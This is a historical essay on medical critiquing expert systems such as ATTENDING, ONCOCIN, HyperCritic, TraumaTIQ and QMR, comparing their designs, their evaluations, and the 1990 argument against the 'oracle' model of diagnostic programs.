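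The program then compared the proposed settings with these goals. It suggested that pure oxygen might be worthwhile, at least until the patient was stable, but warned that more than 60 percent oxygen over a long period could be toxic. It also warned that more PEEP could worsen the pressure in the skull, so although an increase might eventually be necessary, the doctor "might first assess the effect" of pure oxygen. It then discussed ventilation, the removal of carbon dioxide, in the same way.

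This design separated *strategic* knowledge, the goals of treatment, from *tactical* knowledge, the ways of achieving them, such as changing the oxygen or PEEP. The separation allowed the program to explain why a setting was a poor choice by referring to the treatment's goals. It also made the advice more definite than "there is a risk", because the program determined which change to try first.

However, a single setting can help one goal and hurt another. The doctor's higher breathing rate would increase the air moved each minute by 38 percent, from 6.4 to 8.8 liters. This would remove more carbon dioxide, which tends to lower the pressure in the skull, but it would also make the blood even more alkaline. Rennels and Perry Miller print only the oxygenation part of the critique, so their example does not show how the program handled this second conflict.

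Gertner writes that VQ-ATTENDING could not handle interacting goals. The oxygenation example shows that it could at least put one goal ahead of others, so her criticism applies better to cases like the breathing rate, where a change that serves one goal harms another. Rennels and Perry Miller themselves list conflicts between goals among the questions the program left open.

They also ask what such a program should do if the doctor's goals differ from the ones the program assumes. Suppose the doctor kept the oxygen at 60 percent because the patient had already spent a week on high concentrations and the lungs were showing damage. The program would criticize the oxygen setting when the actual disagreement was about goals. They suggest that the program could critique the goals as well as the settings. But VQ-ATTENDING inferred the goals from its description of the patient without asking the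 doctor, and Gertner notes that it could not critique a doctor's choice of goals. This limit is awkward because the design was meant to start from the doctor's own thinking.

### Drugs, tumors and X-rays

HT-ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed with the physician Henry Black and published in 1984, critiqued drug treatment for essential hypertension. Doctors had very many drugs to choose from, and opinions about them were changing fast. Miller envisioned the program as a kind of electronic survey article that could explain to doctors how their treatment style fitted current thinking. A doctor could learn, for example, that a familiar drug was still acceptable but no longer favored as a first choice.

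This use depends on someone constantly revising the knowledge base. One grant abstract for the project, on Grantome, a website that collects grant records, already lists updating HT-ATTENDING's knowledge among the future tasks.

PHEO-ATTENDING, also from 1984, critiqued a doctor's *workup*, the series of tests ordered to confirm or rule out a diagnosis, for pheochromocytoma, a rare tumor of the adrenal gland that can cause high blood pressure. A critic is useful here because the tests are expensive and the tumor is rare. Suppose that 1 in 500 patients tested has the tumor and that a test is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not they have it. The test will produce about 26 false alarms for every tumor it detects, and each may lead to further tests. Miller and his co-authors had to deal with experts who disagreed, as the paper's subtitle, "Modeling Conflicting Expertise", indicates,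 much as ATTENDING had to allow for differences between anesthetists.

Perry Miller and his colleagues applied the approach to diagnosis in ICON. A radiologist entered the findings from a chest X-ray and a proposed diagnosis. ICON then described how the findings related to that diagnosis and which additional findings might clarify it. It could prompt the radiologist to look again for a particular sign. But it worked from the radiologist's description, not the image, so it could not directly detect a shadow the radiologist had overlooked.

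Gertner points out that each of these programs covered only one stage of a case. ICON began with findings and critiqued a diagnosis, while HT-ATTENDING began with a diagnosis and critiqued the treatment. None critiqued a plan that combined diagnosis and treatment, as a trauma surgeon's plan must when the patient needs treatment before the tests are finished.

Perry Miller then built a *shell*, an expert system without the medical knowledge, for others to fill with knowledge of their own fields. *Building an Expert Critiquing System* (2018), a 1980s paper that its publisher put online decades later, describes this shell, called ESSENTIAL-ATTENDING or E-ATTENDING. The shell included a prose generator and a component for analyzing differences, and developers could use it for treatment, workup or diagnosis.

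The E-ATTENDING shell is evidence that some of the work of critiquing is the same across medical fields. But the paper describes it as suited to only some fields, with users in more complex ones expected to extend the program themselves.

### Which fields suit a critiquing system?

Perry Miller built these prototypes partly to find out which features of a medical field make critiquing work. Gertner describes two dimensions Miller identified.

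The first is how independent the decisions are. If they are independent, a program can critique each part of a plan separately. Gertner's example is anesthesia, where the choice of intubation method does not affect the choice of induction drug. In a patient with several injuries, however, the best treatment for a stab wound depends on all the surgeon's other goals, including those for the other wounds. A program for trauma therefore has to evaluate the plan as a whole. In the example with 48 plans, 11 separate assessments would not be enough.

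Even in anesthesia, the choices are only approximately independent. ATTENDING's networks included the option "mask induction with cricoid pressure", in which the patient falls asleep breathing gas from a mask while an assistant presses on the throat to keep stomach contents out of the lungs. This option settles both how to put the patient to sleep and how to protect the airway. Networks can include a few such combinations as separate arcs, but in a field with many of them the networks would no longer be compact.

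The second dimension is the depth of knowledge that a useful critique requires. The easiest fields have an established procedure, such as a written protocol for cancer treatment, and the program only needs to recognize where the doctor departed from it. Ventilator management has no standard protocol, but a program can judge the settings against a few treatment goals, as VQ-ATTENDING did. In the most difficult fields, the program has to reason from basic principles about how the body works.

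A heart failure program under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates this deepest level. Rennels and Perry Miller describe it as a network of several hundred states of the heart and circulation, connected by cause and effect. The program could change one variable, such as the resistance of the blood vessels, and follow the effects through the network. It was not a critiquing system, but a critic that reasoned from basic principles would need a model of this kind in addition to everything ATTENDING had.

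These dimensions predict how hard a critic is to build, not how much doctors need one. Perry Miller's main argument for critiquing was that competent doctors treat similar patients differently. A critic is easiest to build for a field with a detailed protocol, but the protocol leaves doctors the least room to differ, so a program that prints it might do nearly as well. Where doctors differ most, there is usually no protocol to check against, and the program needs deeper knowledge. Anesthesia was a favorable place to start because it has a lot of legitimate variation and its decisions are mostly independent, so ATTENDING's success there is weaker evidence that critiquing would work in fields such as trauma.

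Gertner proposes a further dimension, the extent to which decisions are a matter of preference. She contrasts medicine with JANUS, a program that critiques kitchen designs. JANUS can check a design against building codes and safety standards without working out the best place for the stove, because that is up to the owner. Gertner has a medical critic work out its own plan first because few medical decisions are purely a matter of the doctor's preference.

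Perry Miller put more weight on anesthetists' room for subjective judgment. The two positions differ mainly in how much of the variation between doctors counts as harmless. ATTENDING's handling of the asthmatic's case is compatible with either, since thiopental was a legitimate choice in general but probably a worse one for that patient.

### What the prototypes established

Rennels and Perry Miller wrote in 1988 that none of the systems they surveyed, including ATTENDING and VQ-ATTENDING, was in clinical operation. They described the work as *exploratory programming*, in which researchers write a partial solution to find out where the difficulties lie, and did not regard the lack of clinical use as a failure. The grant abstract on Grantome likewise gives the project's purpose as exploring the design issues in building critiquing systems.

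By that standard the prototypes did well. They showed that a computer could take a doctor's plan, find its specific risks for a particular patient, and produce a readable discussion of alternatives, which was not obviously possible before 1983. They also exposed problems that would have been hard to foresee without building them, such as what to do when a doctor's goals differ from those built into the program.

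But developers choose their printed examples, so an example cannot show how often the program's critiques were correct. That requires running the program on a series of patients whom the developers did not pick for the purpose. Rennels and Perry Miller report a test of this kind for another prototype, the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which gave advice on dosing digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. In 1976, its developers ran it on the records of 19 patients, all those receiving digitalis in one hospital's cardiology service during a month except those on a stable routine dose. The program detected all four cases of poisoning before the patients' doctors did and raised no false alarms in the other 15 patients.

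This is much stronger evidence than a single example, but the sample is small. A program that raised false alarms in 18 percent of such patients would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 15. The test also used old records, so no doctor saw the program's advice in time to act on it.

Using a program at the bedside can reveal other limitations. Scientists at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco tried a "smart alarm" for ventilators on 157 patients after heart surgery, and interviewed the nurses about the 476 alarms that occurred over six months. The kinds of alarm the nurses considered most useful occurred fewer than six times a month. Useful warnings from a critiquing system may also be rare, and they would take more work to get. The alarm read the ventilator's signals automatically, but an anesthetist would have to enter a plan into ATTENDING for every patient to receive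 an important warning for a few of them.

An accurate critique that a doctor reads may still not help if the doctor already knew about the risk or if changing the plan makes no difference to the patient. Testing whether critiques help requires comparing doctors who have the program with doctors who do not, because a demonstration of the program's output cannot show this. According to a later abstract on Grantome, Perry Miller's group planned to have outside specialists review 25 of HT-ATTENDING's critiques and to run a controlled experiment at Yale's Primary Care Center.

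## Other critiquing programs: ONCOCIN, HyperCritic and TraumaTIQ

ONCOCIN, a Stanford program for cancer chemotherapy, began as an oracle, but its builders converted it into a critiquing system after doctors complained. Its name combines *oncology* with MYCIN. In *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe its two main parts: the Reasoner, a rule-based consultant that worked out the treatment, and the Interviewer, which controlled the terminal doctors used.

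ONCOCIN's rules came from chemotherapy *protocols*, detailed written plans for treating a type of cancer. A protocol specifies which drugs a patient receives at each visit and how much to reduce the doses if, for example, the white blood cell count has fallen. ONCOCIN originally applied the protocol to the patient's data and displayed a recommendation. A doctor could override it but had to justify the decision every time, and Gertner reports that doctors had significant difficulty with this requirement. Protocols do not anticipate every patient, so even a doctor with a good reason for departing from one had to type in the reason.

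### ONCOCIN: comparing two plans from the top down

In 1983, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe changed ONCOCIN so that it still worked out its own treatment plan but did not display it until the doctor had entered one. A new component, the *hierarchical plan analyzer*, arranged both plans in levels, from the most general decision to the most specific, and compared them from the top down. It reported the most general difference that accounted for the rest. If the plans did not differ significantly, the doctor could carry on without justifying anything.

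Suppose a protocol for Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, alternates between two four-drug combinations, MOPP and ABVD, which share no drugs. ONCOCIN concludes that the patient is due for MOPP, with one of its drugs, procarbazine, at 75 percent of the full dose because of a low white cell count. The doctor instead enters ABVD at full doses.

| Level | Program's plan | Doctor's plan | Result |
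|---|---|---|---|
| Treat today or wait | Treat | Treat | Same |
| Drug combination | MOPP | ABVD | Different, so the program reports this |
| Dose of each drug | Procarbazine 75%, the rest 100% | All 100% | Not discussed |

An item-by-item comparison would list eight differences, because the doctor's plan omits four drugs and includes four others instead. All eight follow from one disagreement, and discussing the dose of procarbazine is pointless if the doctor doesn't intend to give it. If the doctor had entered MOPP with a full dose of procarbazine, the analyzer would have continued to the lowest level and reported only that dose.

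The doctor could then ask how ONCOCIN had reached its conclusion. The program displayed an English translation of the rule it had used and added the facts behind the rule to an *agenda*, a list from which the doctor chose what to have explained next. In this example, the rule might be that a patient who received ABVD last time gets MOPP this time. A doctor who asked about the last treatment might discover that somebody had recorded it wrongly.

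Langlotz and Shortliffe had to restructure ONCOCIN's rule base before this could work. An oracle's rules only have to produce the right dose, so one rule can skip an intermediate decision or combine several. But the analyzer needs a separate conclusion to compare at each level of the hierarchy. Separate conclusions also make the explanations clearer, because a rule that mixes drug choice with dose adjustment becomes a confusing paragraph when the program translates it into English.

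Gertner points out that ONCOCIN could explain its own plan but not what was wrong with the doctor's. She also considers the agenda somewhat awkward and slow, though perhaps acceptable in a session before treatment begins. Van der Lei adds that this type of critic relies on the assumption that the doctor intends to follow the protocol. The program therefore doesn't need to work out the doctor's intentions, but it can only criticize departures from the protocol.

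### HyperCritic: reading the plan from the medical record

Johan van der Lei developed HyperCritic at Erasmus University in Rotterdam to comment on how general practitioners treated high blood pressure. The program could not ask the doctor questions, so all its information came from ELIAS, a commercial electronic record system installed at over 200 Dutch sites. ELIAS users typically no longer kept paper records.

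HyperCritic first translated the record into its own description of the patient. It replaced the brand names of drugs with generic ones and sorted laboratory results into categories such as "normal" and "increased", since each laboratory had its own normal range. Some entries required an inference, such as that a patient prescribed ibuprofen probably had muscle or joint pain.

It then looked for the doctor's decisions by comparing the prescriptions from the current visit with earlier ones. The doctor might have started or stopped a drug, increased or decreased its dose, or continued it unchanged. Combinations of these events had their own descriptions, so stopping one drug and starting another at the same visit counted as replacing it. Each event triggered a set of *critiquing tasks*, which van der Lei divided into four kinds:

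| Kind of task | What the program looks for | Example of a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A step that should come before the decision and is missing | The patient started drug treatment without a cholesterol measurement |
| Selection | A reason why the decision may be a poor choice | The doctor chose a short-acting diuretic, when long-acting ones suit hypertension |
| Monitoring | A regular check that is missing or out of date | Nobody has measured potassium during treatment with a diuretic that can lower it |
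| Responding | A finding that calls for some action | The patient has a cough, which the drug can cause |

Van der Lei prints HyperCritic's comments on a 47-year-old man whose company doctor had found high blood pressure. In May 1989 his family doctor prescribed 25 mg of captopril a day, and HyperCritic flagged the lack of a cholesterol measurement in the record. In July the man complained of a cough. His blood pressure was still high, so the doctor raised the captopril to 75 mg a day and prescribed noscapine, a cough medicine.

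HyperCritic made three comments on the July visit. The recommended next dose of captopril was 50 mg, not 75 mg. The doctor should have checked the man's kidney function about four weeks after starting the drug. Captopril can cause a tickling cough, so the doctor should consider stopping it if it explained the man's cough.

The doctor had also written that members of the man's family had a similar cough, which suggests an infection. HyperCritic could not interpret free text, but van der Lei writes that it would have made the same comment even if the information had been coded, because it could not judge whether a comment was relevant given other findings. He named the program HyperCritic because of comments like this one.

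He assumes that the doctor probably knew about the side effect. That is plausible, but the record doesn't mention it, and coughing in the family does not rule out captopril as the cause. A doctor who has already found a satisfactory explanation might also benefit from hearing another, so the comment may have been more useful than its author thought.

### Separating medical facts from critiquing knowledge

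Earlier programs that commented on medical records mixed medical facts with instructions for using them. In CARE, an American reminder system, one rule warned against beta blockers, a class of drugs for high blood pressure, in patients with Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Van der Lei removed the specific drug and disease from rules like this, leaving a general procedure. Whenever a doctor starts a patient on a drug, the procedure looks up the drug's contraindications, checks the record for them, and reports any it finds.

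The procedure is part of the program's *critiquing knowledge*, while a separate *medical fact base* contains the contraindications of particular drugs. To add the fact that thiazide diuretics can lower potassium, an expert selected the drug, the side effect, its frequency and its importance from menus. The expert did not have to tell the program to report low potassium in a patient taking a thiazide, because a responding task already did this for every side effect of every drug.

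This also makes a program easier to keep up to date. HyperCritic used a single side effect to screen for contraindications, request tests, suggest a cause for an abnormal result, and warn against combining two drugs, among other things. In CARE, each of these uses needed its own rule. If researchers later decided that the drug did not cause the side effect, somebody would have to search the rules for the drug's name. In HyperCritic, they could delete one fact, and the program would remove the monitoring requirements that depended on it.

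The disadvantage of general procedures is that they do not allow for exceptions. CARE's programmers could add a condition to a rule so that it did not apply in an unusual situation, but HyperCritic reported every possible side effect it found, and its design provided no way to suppress a particular report.

### When the record leaves out the reasons

A medical record mostly lists what the doctor did and gives few of the reasons. Before describing HyperCritic, van der Lei and two colleagues tested whether even a person could criticize treatment from such a record. They gave an internist with an interest in hypertension the printed records of five patients and collected 48 comments, which they then showed to the general practitioner who had treated the patients. The general practitioner considered 23 of them irrelevant or only partly relevant, 10 of these because the internist had misunderstood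 the treatment.

For example, the internist had criticized some blood tests as superfluous, but the patient had asked for them because a relative with hypertension had recently died of a rare disease that the tests could rule out. In another case the internist considered the starting dose of a drug too low, but the doctor had prescribed it for something other than hypertension. Three other general practitioners also judged the comments and largely failed to detect the misunderstandings. A reviewer who sees only the record can therefore agree with a criticism that the treating doctor knows is mistaken.

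Van der Lei designed HyperCritic never to label a test unnecessary just because the record gave no reason for it. This avoided errors like the internist's, but it also prevented the program from detecting tests that really were unnecessary.

The problem also affects comments on drugs. In another of van der Lei's examples, a doctor replaced metoprolol with pindolol. HyperCritic commented that the patient had taken metoprolol for only 11 days, and that its effect takes at least 14 days to judge. But the record of that visit mentions agitation and palpitations, so the doctor may well have stopped the drug because the patient tolerated it badly. In that case it would not matter whether the drug had had time to work. The program's next comment identified depression as a possible side effect of both drugs, but nothing in the program connected this with the comment about stopping too early.

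Preparation and monitoring tasks pose a further difficulty because they produce a comment when something is missing from the record. A doctor may have checked a patient's kidney function without entering the result, or may have read it in a hospital letter.

### TraumaTIQ: inferring the goal behind an order

Abigail Gertner's TraumaTIQ was the critiquing module for TraumAID, the Pennsylvania trauma program. A surgeon treating a gunshot wound has no time to type a plan, so Gertner designed TraumaTIQ to infer the plan from the orders a nurse enters at a computer in the emergency room. Many procedures need equipment or a trip to another room, which leaves time after the order for a comment to change what is done.

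The program had to work out what each order was for. Inferring people's goals from their actions is called *plan recognition*, and the version that Gertner needed is *keyhole recognition*, in which the person under observation makes no effort to explain. The method in her 1994 proposal relied on TraumAID's own plan for the patient:

1. If the order is already part of TraumAID's plan, attribute to the doctor the goals that it serves there.
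2. If it isn't, look for a goal that TraumAID currently considers relevant and that the order could serve.
3. If there is no such goal, check whether the order fits a line of diagnosis already under way, since the doctor may simply be a few steps ahead of the program.
4. If this also fails, leave the order unexplained, unless TraumAID's knowledge base contains only one possible goal for it.

This method gives the doctor the benefit of the doubt because Gertner assumed that the head of a trauma team would usually have appropriate goals, and would more often pursue them imperfectly than pursue the wrong ones.

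Next, the program compared the doctor's inferred plan with TraumAID's. It looked for relevant goals that the doctor had not addressed, orders without a relevant goal, poor choices of procedure for a good goal, and actions in the wrong order. It did not report a neglected goal immediately, because the doctor might be about to deal with it. Gertner's rule of thumb was to wait until about 10 percent of the safe time had passed, or roughly three minutes for a goal that had to be addressed within half an hour.

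Finally, TraumaTIQ filtered the differences by importance. Gertner proposed to leave out tolerable errors, mention potentially harmful ones as simple reminders, and present potentially fatal ones as warnings. The program would usually not mention an unnecessary dose of antibiotics, but it would mention an unnecessary peritoneal lavage, an invasive test for bleeding in the abdomen. Deciding which errors are tolerable is difficult, since Gertner found that expert judges rarely agreed about individual errors. For the finished program, Gertner (1996) estimated a *disutility* for each error, a number for how bad it was, and set thresholds for commenting.

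Gertner illustrates the method with a patient who has a gunshot wound in the abdomen and has lost feeling in both legs. From these findings, TraumAID sets the goal of checking for a fracture in the lower spine. Either a lateral (sideways) X-ray of the abdomen or a CT scan can check for this, but TraumAID ranks the X-ray first because it is faster. TraumaTIQ displays nothing if the doctor orders the X-ray. If the doctor orders the CT scan, the program infers that the doctor has the same goal and suggests the X-ray instead.

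Suppose that the patient also has blood in the urine. TraumAID now has to check for a kidney injury, and its only procedure for this is a CT scan. Since the scan can show the spine too, TraumAID plans one scan for both goals. An order for the CT scan now produces no comment, while an order for the X-ray alone produces two. One comment, which appears only after the doctor has had a reasonable time to order a CT scan, suggests the scan to check the kidneys. The other suggests using a CT scan for the spine as well. TraumaTIQ reviewed all pending orders whenever new information arrived, so an order could become right or wrong while the patient was waiting.

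Gertner's method could also misinterpret an order from a doctor who was ahead of the program. For example, a doctor might suspect a kidney injury before anyone has found blood in the urine, and order a CT scan to check for it. Checking for a spinal fracture is already one of TraumAID's goals, so the program attributes the scan to that goal and never reaches the step that allows for a doctor who is working faster. It then recommends an X-ray, which would not answer the doctor's question. The comment still includes the supposed reason, "to check for fracture of the lumbar vertebrae", so the doctor can see the misunderstanding and ignore the advice.

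### Choices in designing a critic

These programs critique plans in different ways. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, distinguishes a *differential* approach, which compares the user's plan with a standard solution, from an *analytical* one, which evaluates aspects of the plan directly. ONCOCIN's critic was purely differential. HyperCritic was mostly analytical, since it checked each decision against known limits without working out the best treatment for the patient.

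A differential critic can suggest a complete alternative and account for how goals interact, as TraumaTIQ did with the single CT scan. An analytical critic can identify what is wrong with the user's plan, but it may miss that the plan is poor as a whole. For example, a doctor could prescribe a second-rate drug at the right dose, with all the recommended tests, and HyperCritic would have nothing to comment on.

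This distinction also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether critics are easier to build than oracles. Hagglund writes both that a critiquing system is typically more complicated to build and that critiquing is possible with only partial knowledge of a field. Both claims are reasonable if the extra work is mainly in building differential critics, while analytical critics are mainly the ones that need only partial knowledge. Hagglund also suggests that developers could start with a partial critic, gain experience with it, and expand its knowledge until it can solve problems by itself.

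| Program | Source of the doctor's plan | Standard of comparison | When it comments | Who starts the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTENDING | The doctor enters it | Risks of alternative techniques | On the whole plan, before the operation | Doctor |
| ONCOCIN's critic | The doctor enters it | Its own plan, from the protocol | On the whole plan for a visit | Doctor, who also asks for explanations |
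| HyperCritic | Prescriptions in the record | Known limits and requirements | Visit by visit | Program |
| TraumaTIQ | Orders during treatment | Its own plan, with a filter for importance | Continuously | Program |

Critiquing systems also differ in whether they wait for a complete plan. ONCOCIN's critic could treat a missing drug as an omission because the doctor had finished entering the treatment. TraumaTIQ had to infer whether the doctor had overlooked a missing test or was about to order it, but it could comment while there was still time to cancel an order.

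Critics also differ in whether the doctor asks for the comments. HyperCritic and TraumaTIQ gave unsolicited advice, which saves the doctor from having to request it but makes irrelevant comments a bigger problem. Van der Lei therefore designed HyperCritic to make relevant comments rather than many comments. Gertner expects simpler alerting systems to produce many unnecessary comments, because they display a reminder even if the doctor already plans to deal with the problem. A critic that knows the doctor's plan can leave out such reminders.

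### Critics outside medicine

Engineers and programmers were using similar programs by the mid-1980s. CRITTER (1984) evaluated designs for digital circuits, and Gerhard Fischer's critic for the programming language Lisp (1987) suggested changes that would make code easier to read or faster to run. Archie responded to an architect's design with stories about problems in existing buildings. By 1993 there were enough applications for an international workshop on critiquing. Hagglund even counts the spell checker as a simple critic, although it relies more on an algorithm than on expert knowledge.

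Design suits critiquing partly because people often do the work on a computer. The kitchen planner JANUS could measure the distance between the stove and the sink directly from the drawing and explain which rule a layout broke. The designer did not have to enter the plan a second time, and the program did not rely on information about a patient's condition that might be wrong. But a critic with complete access to the user's work may still lack information about its purpose. Fischer's Lisp critic could read every line of a program but could not determine whether the program would still work correctly after its suggested changes.

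## The 1990 announcement of the oracle model's demise

Randolph Miller and Masarie were both at the University of Pittsburgh when they declared the oracle model dead in 1990. In the abstract of their paper, they write that time had tempered the 1970s enthusiasm for artificial intelligence in medicine with realism. They believed that early developers had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic programs by adopting "an ambitious model for diagnostic decision support". Their evidence was how their own views had changed over the previous decade, as INTERNIST-1 gave way to its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

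Most people in 1990 would have accepted that doctors were not using the programs, but the claim that the programs' design was partly responsible is more debatable.

Edward Shortliffe (1991), in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, agreed with them and summarized their case as two complaints. The oracle model made poor use of doctors' special skills as observers, and it gave users too little control over the session, including over which parts of the program's knowledge to apply to the case. Shortliffe had built MYCIN, an oracle from a different university, so his agreement gives their case some independent support.

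### What INTERNIST-1 demanded of its users

According to Randolph Miller, an INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes, which the doctor spent translating the case into the program's vocabulary, typing it in, and watching the program work slowly through it. A doctor who consulted it about two difficult patients a day would have spent two to three hours doing so.

Few doctors could use INTERNIST-I. Running a case required an account at SUMEX-AIM, a computing facility at Stanford, and only people supported by a federal research grant could get one. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* lists the PDP-10, the DEC 2060 and the VAX 780 as the machines that could run the program, and a doctor would not have had any of these in the office.

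The program also could not represent much of what a doctor notices, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. In appendicitis, the pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had pain in the lower right and fever for a long time before any pain around the navel. INTERNIST-1 received the same list of findings for both patients, except that the user entered "abdomen pain acute" for one and "abdomen pain chronic" for the other.

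It also handled severity badly, and it could not reason about anatomy like a neurologist, who first works out where the nervous system is damaged and then looks for the cause.

In the mid-1980s the group split over what to do about this. Harry Pople worked on new reasoning methods that could deal with time, location and severity, under the names INTERNIST-II and CADUCEUS. These methods needed a much richer knowledge base, and medical journals rarely described the course of a disease consistently enough to supply one. Jack Myers had already spent about ten years on the existing knowledge base and remarked that he did not have another person-century left. Myers and Randolph Miller kept the knowledge base as it was and changed what doctors could do with it.

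Project members rejected the oracle model partly because they had come to realize that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a hard case. An oracle takes over the whole problem, from the first finding to the final diagnosis, even if the doctor has already solved most of it. Suppose a doctor has narrowed the cause of a patient's jaundice to two liver diseases and wants to know which test would distinguish them. INTERNIST-1 could help with that, but only after the doctor had entered the entire case, about 65 findings in the published example.

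Randolph Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, called the oracle model's replacement a "catalyst" model and illustrated it with a row of letters from A to Z. The idea seems to be that a doctor stuck between L and M needs help with only that step. The doctor is the "pilot", and the program provides tools for the steps where the doctor gets stuck.

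This is a good argument for doctors who know where they are stuck, but it is much weaker for a doctor who is confident and wrong, because that doctor has no reason to open the toolkit. An oracle that works through the whole case might at least bring up a disease that nobody had considered.

### QMR's three levels

QMR grew out of one of Randolph Miller's early jobs, which was to print the knowledge base for Myers every month, several hundred pages at a time. After the IBM PC appeared, he wrote programs that displayed and sorted the same material on the screen, and later added diagnostic procedures like those of INTERNIST-1. *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Randolph Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) explains that both programs used one knowledge base, which then described 570 diseases.

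| Level | A question the doctor might have | What QMR did |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic textbook | Which diseases closely resemble acute gout? | Displayed part of the knowledge base, sorted to suit the question |
| Tool for combining findings | Which disease, or group of related diseases, best fits these few findings? | Ranked the possibilities |
| Full consultant | What is wrong with this patient? | Analyzed the whole case, as INTERNIST-1 had done |

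At the first level, a doctor could look up the findings of a disease or all the diseases that can cause a finding. In an account of QMR as a teaching tool, Randolph Miller writes that the knowledge base covered about 600 disorders, with an average of 85 findings each, and over 4,250 different findings in all. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits had already suggested in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that such lookups might be the most useful thing to do with INTERNIST-1's data. A printed textbook might say only that a finding occurs "frequently", while the knowledge base gave each finding a number for its frequency.

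The published example of the second level starts with four findings: fever, a systolic murmur at the left edge of the breastbone, a slightly enlarged spleen, and a hematocrit below 35 (red cells make up less than 35 percent of the blood). QMR quickly produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, a slowly developing infection of the heart's lining and valves, ranked first. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukemia, as well as rheumatoid arthritis complicated by both Felty's syndrome (an enlarged spleen and a shortage of white blood cells) and the anemia that often accompanies chronic disease.

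The entry for rheumatoid arthritis combines three disorders, which is hard to do with a book. The knowledge base kept a complication's findings in the complication's own profile, so a doctor who looked up only rheumatoid arthritis might not have found an explanation for the spleen. The 600 disorders make about 180,000 possible pairs and 36 million possible trios, far too many to list. The function looked for sets of *closely related* diseases. If it used the recorded links between disorders, about eight per disease, it would have had fewer than 5,000 pairs to consider.

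Even so, 135 possibilities are a lot for four findings. Schwartz and his co-authors had warned in 1987 that lists from such a database are usually too long to narrow the diagnosis much, though they can serve as a checklist against forgetting something.

The list is more useful when the correct diagnosis ranks higher. In the 1990s, two doctors in Calgary separately entered the records of 154 hospital patients into QMR, using only what was known when each patient was referred. QMR ranked the correct diagnosis among the first five for 40 percent of the patients with one doctor's entries and 36 percent with the other's. For a woman with an abscess near the ovary, whose symptoms had many possible causes, QMR listed over 200 diseases and ranked the correct one 156th.

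The third level was still an oracle, and a doctor could hand the whole case over to it. Randolph Miller describes this level as equivalent to INTERNIST-1. The "demise" therefore meant that the oracle was no longer the only way to use the program.

QMR also had smaller tools. One screened for the complications of a known disease. For diabetes, it grouped signs of eye damage, such as hard deposits in the retina, with signs of damage to the kidneys and the heart's arteries. Another generated fictional patients for students to diagnose.

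### Where QMR was a critic

One of these tools was the critiquing function. QMR ranked the findings that a suspected diagnosis explained and the expected findings that were absent. It also listed findings nobody had mentioned yet that would be good to check next to help confirm the diagnosis.

The profile of alcoholic hepatitis shows roughly what a doctor would have seen. The invented patient scored by hand earlier had a history of alcoholism, a tender liver, jaundice, fever, arthritis and a normal appetite. If the doctor suggested alcoholic hepatitis, the first four findings would appear as explained, the arthritis would remain unexplained, and loss of appetite would appear as expected but absent. The next steps might include blood tests for bilirubin and liver enzymes, which are usually or often abnormal in the disease, and perhaps a biopsy to look for Mallory bodies.

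INTERNIST-1 would have reduced all of this to a score of zero. The critique is more informative because the doctor can judge whether a normal appetite counts against the diagnosis in this patient.

But QMR's critique compared the case with the profile of only one disease. Because many diseases share findings, the critique of a wrong diagnosis could look reassuring. If a doctor had asked QMR to critique primary biliary cirrhosis, the losing diagnosis for the woman with jaundice in the 1981 consultation, it would probably have listed many explained findings, because the disease has so much in common with chronic active hepatitis. The doctor would have had to use another function to find the stronger diagnosis.

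ATTENDING began every session with the doctor's plan and automatically discussed alternatives to it. QMR offered critiquing as one menu option alongside an oracle. It critiqued only diagnoses, so a doctor could not enter a proposed treatment and get comments on its risks.

The references in the 1990 paper fit this reading. Randolph Miller and Masarie cite fourteen works, six by their own group. They cite Perry Miller once, as the editor of a 1988 collection, and cite neither the original ATTENDING paper nor *Expert Critiquing Systems*. Their remedy for the oracle model was to put the doctor in control of the session, and critiquing was one of the functions the doctor could choose.

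### The consultation service at Pittsburgh

The list does include a prospective evaluation of a program with patients. Richard Bankowitz and colleagues, including Randolph Miller, had set up a diagnostic consultation service at Pittsburgh that used QMR, and published the evaluation in 1989. The group also studied how the service affected the thinking of doctors in training, who wrote down their possible diagnoses for 31 patients over eight weeks, before and after the QMR consultation.

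| After the consultation | Cases out of 31 |
|---|---|
| The list of diagnoses had a new entry | 14 |
| The list had the same entries in a different order | 7 |
| The doctors ruled out a diagnosis | 8 |
| The doctors planned an additional laboratory test | 10 |
| The doctors changed the order of planned tests | 2 |
| The doctors dropped a laboratory test | 1 |

The doctors rated the consultation as educational in 81 percent of cases and as helpful for managing the patient in the same share.

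QMR clearly led these doctors to consider new diagnoses, but these figures do not show that the diagnoses were right, because a new entry on the list counted as an effect whether or not the patient had the disease. The study also had no comparison group, and doctors who spend more time on a case or discuss it with a colleague may also think of another diagnosis. With only 31 cases, the true share in which QMR would add a diagnosis could plausibly be from about 27 to 64 percent.

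Doctors planned an extra test in ten cases and dropped a test in one. Some of the extra tests may have been what the patient needed, but the program did not make the workup cheaper.

*A Method for Assessing the Impact of a Computer-Based Decision Support System* (Bankowitz, Lave and McNeil, 1992) describes a randomized trial of QMR on hospital wards. The investigators hypothesized that QMR would lead to more efficient use of information and so reduce tests and costs. The outcomes were length of stay, the number and types of tests, and total charges. The investigators also recorded how uncertain the admitting doctors were at the start. The paper covers the trial's design and early experience but gives no results.

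None of this compares an oracle with a toolkit. If the service worked as its name suggests, doctors brought it a case and got suggestions back, which is closer to the oracle model that Randolph Miller and Masarie were declaring dead than to a doctor controlling the program.

### How far to trust the builders

Randolph Miller and Masarie were describing a single project, and they had a stake in how people saw it. Masarie left the university in 1990, the year the paper appeared, to form a company that sold QMR. Randolph Miller received royalties and gave most of them to charity. Whatever they intended, their paper was also good publicity for the new design, because it declared the old one dead and presented its successor.

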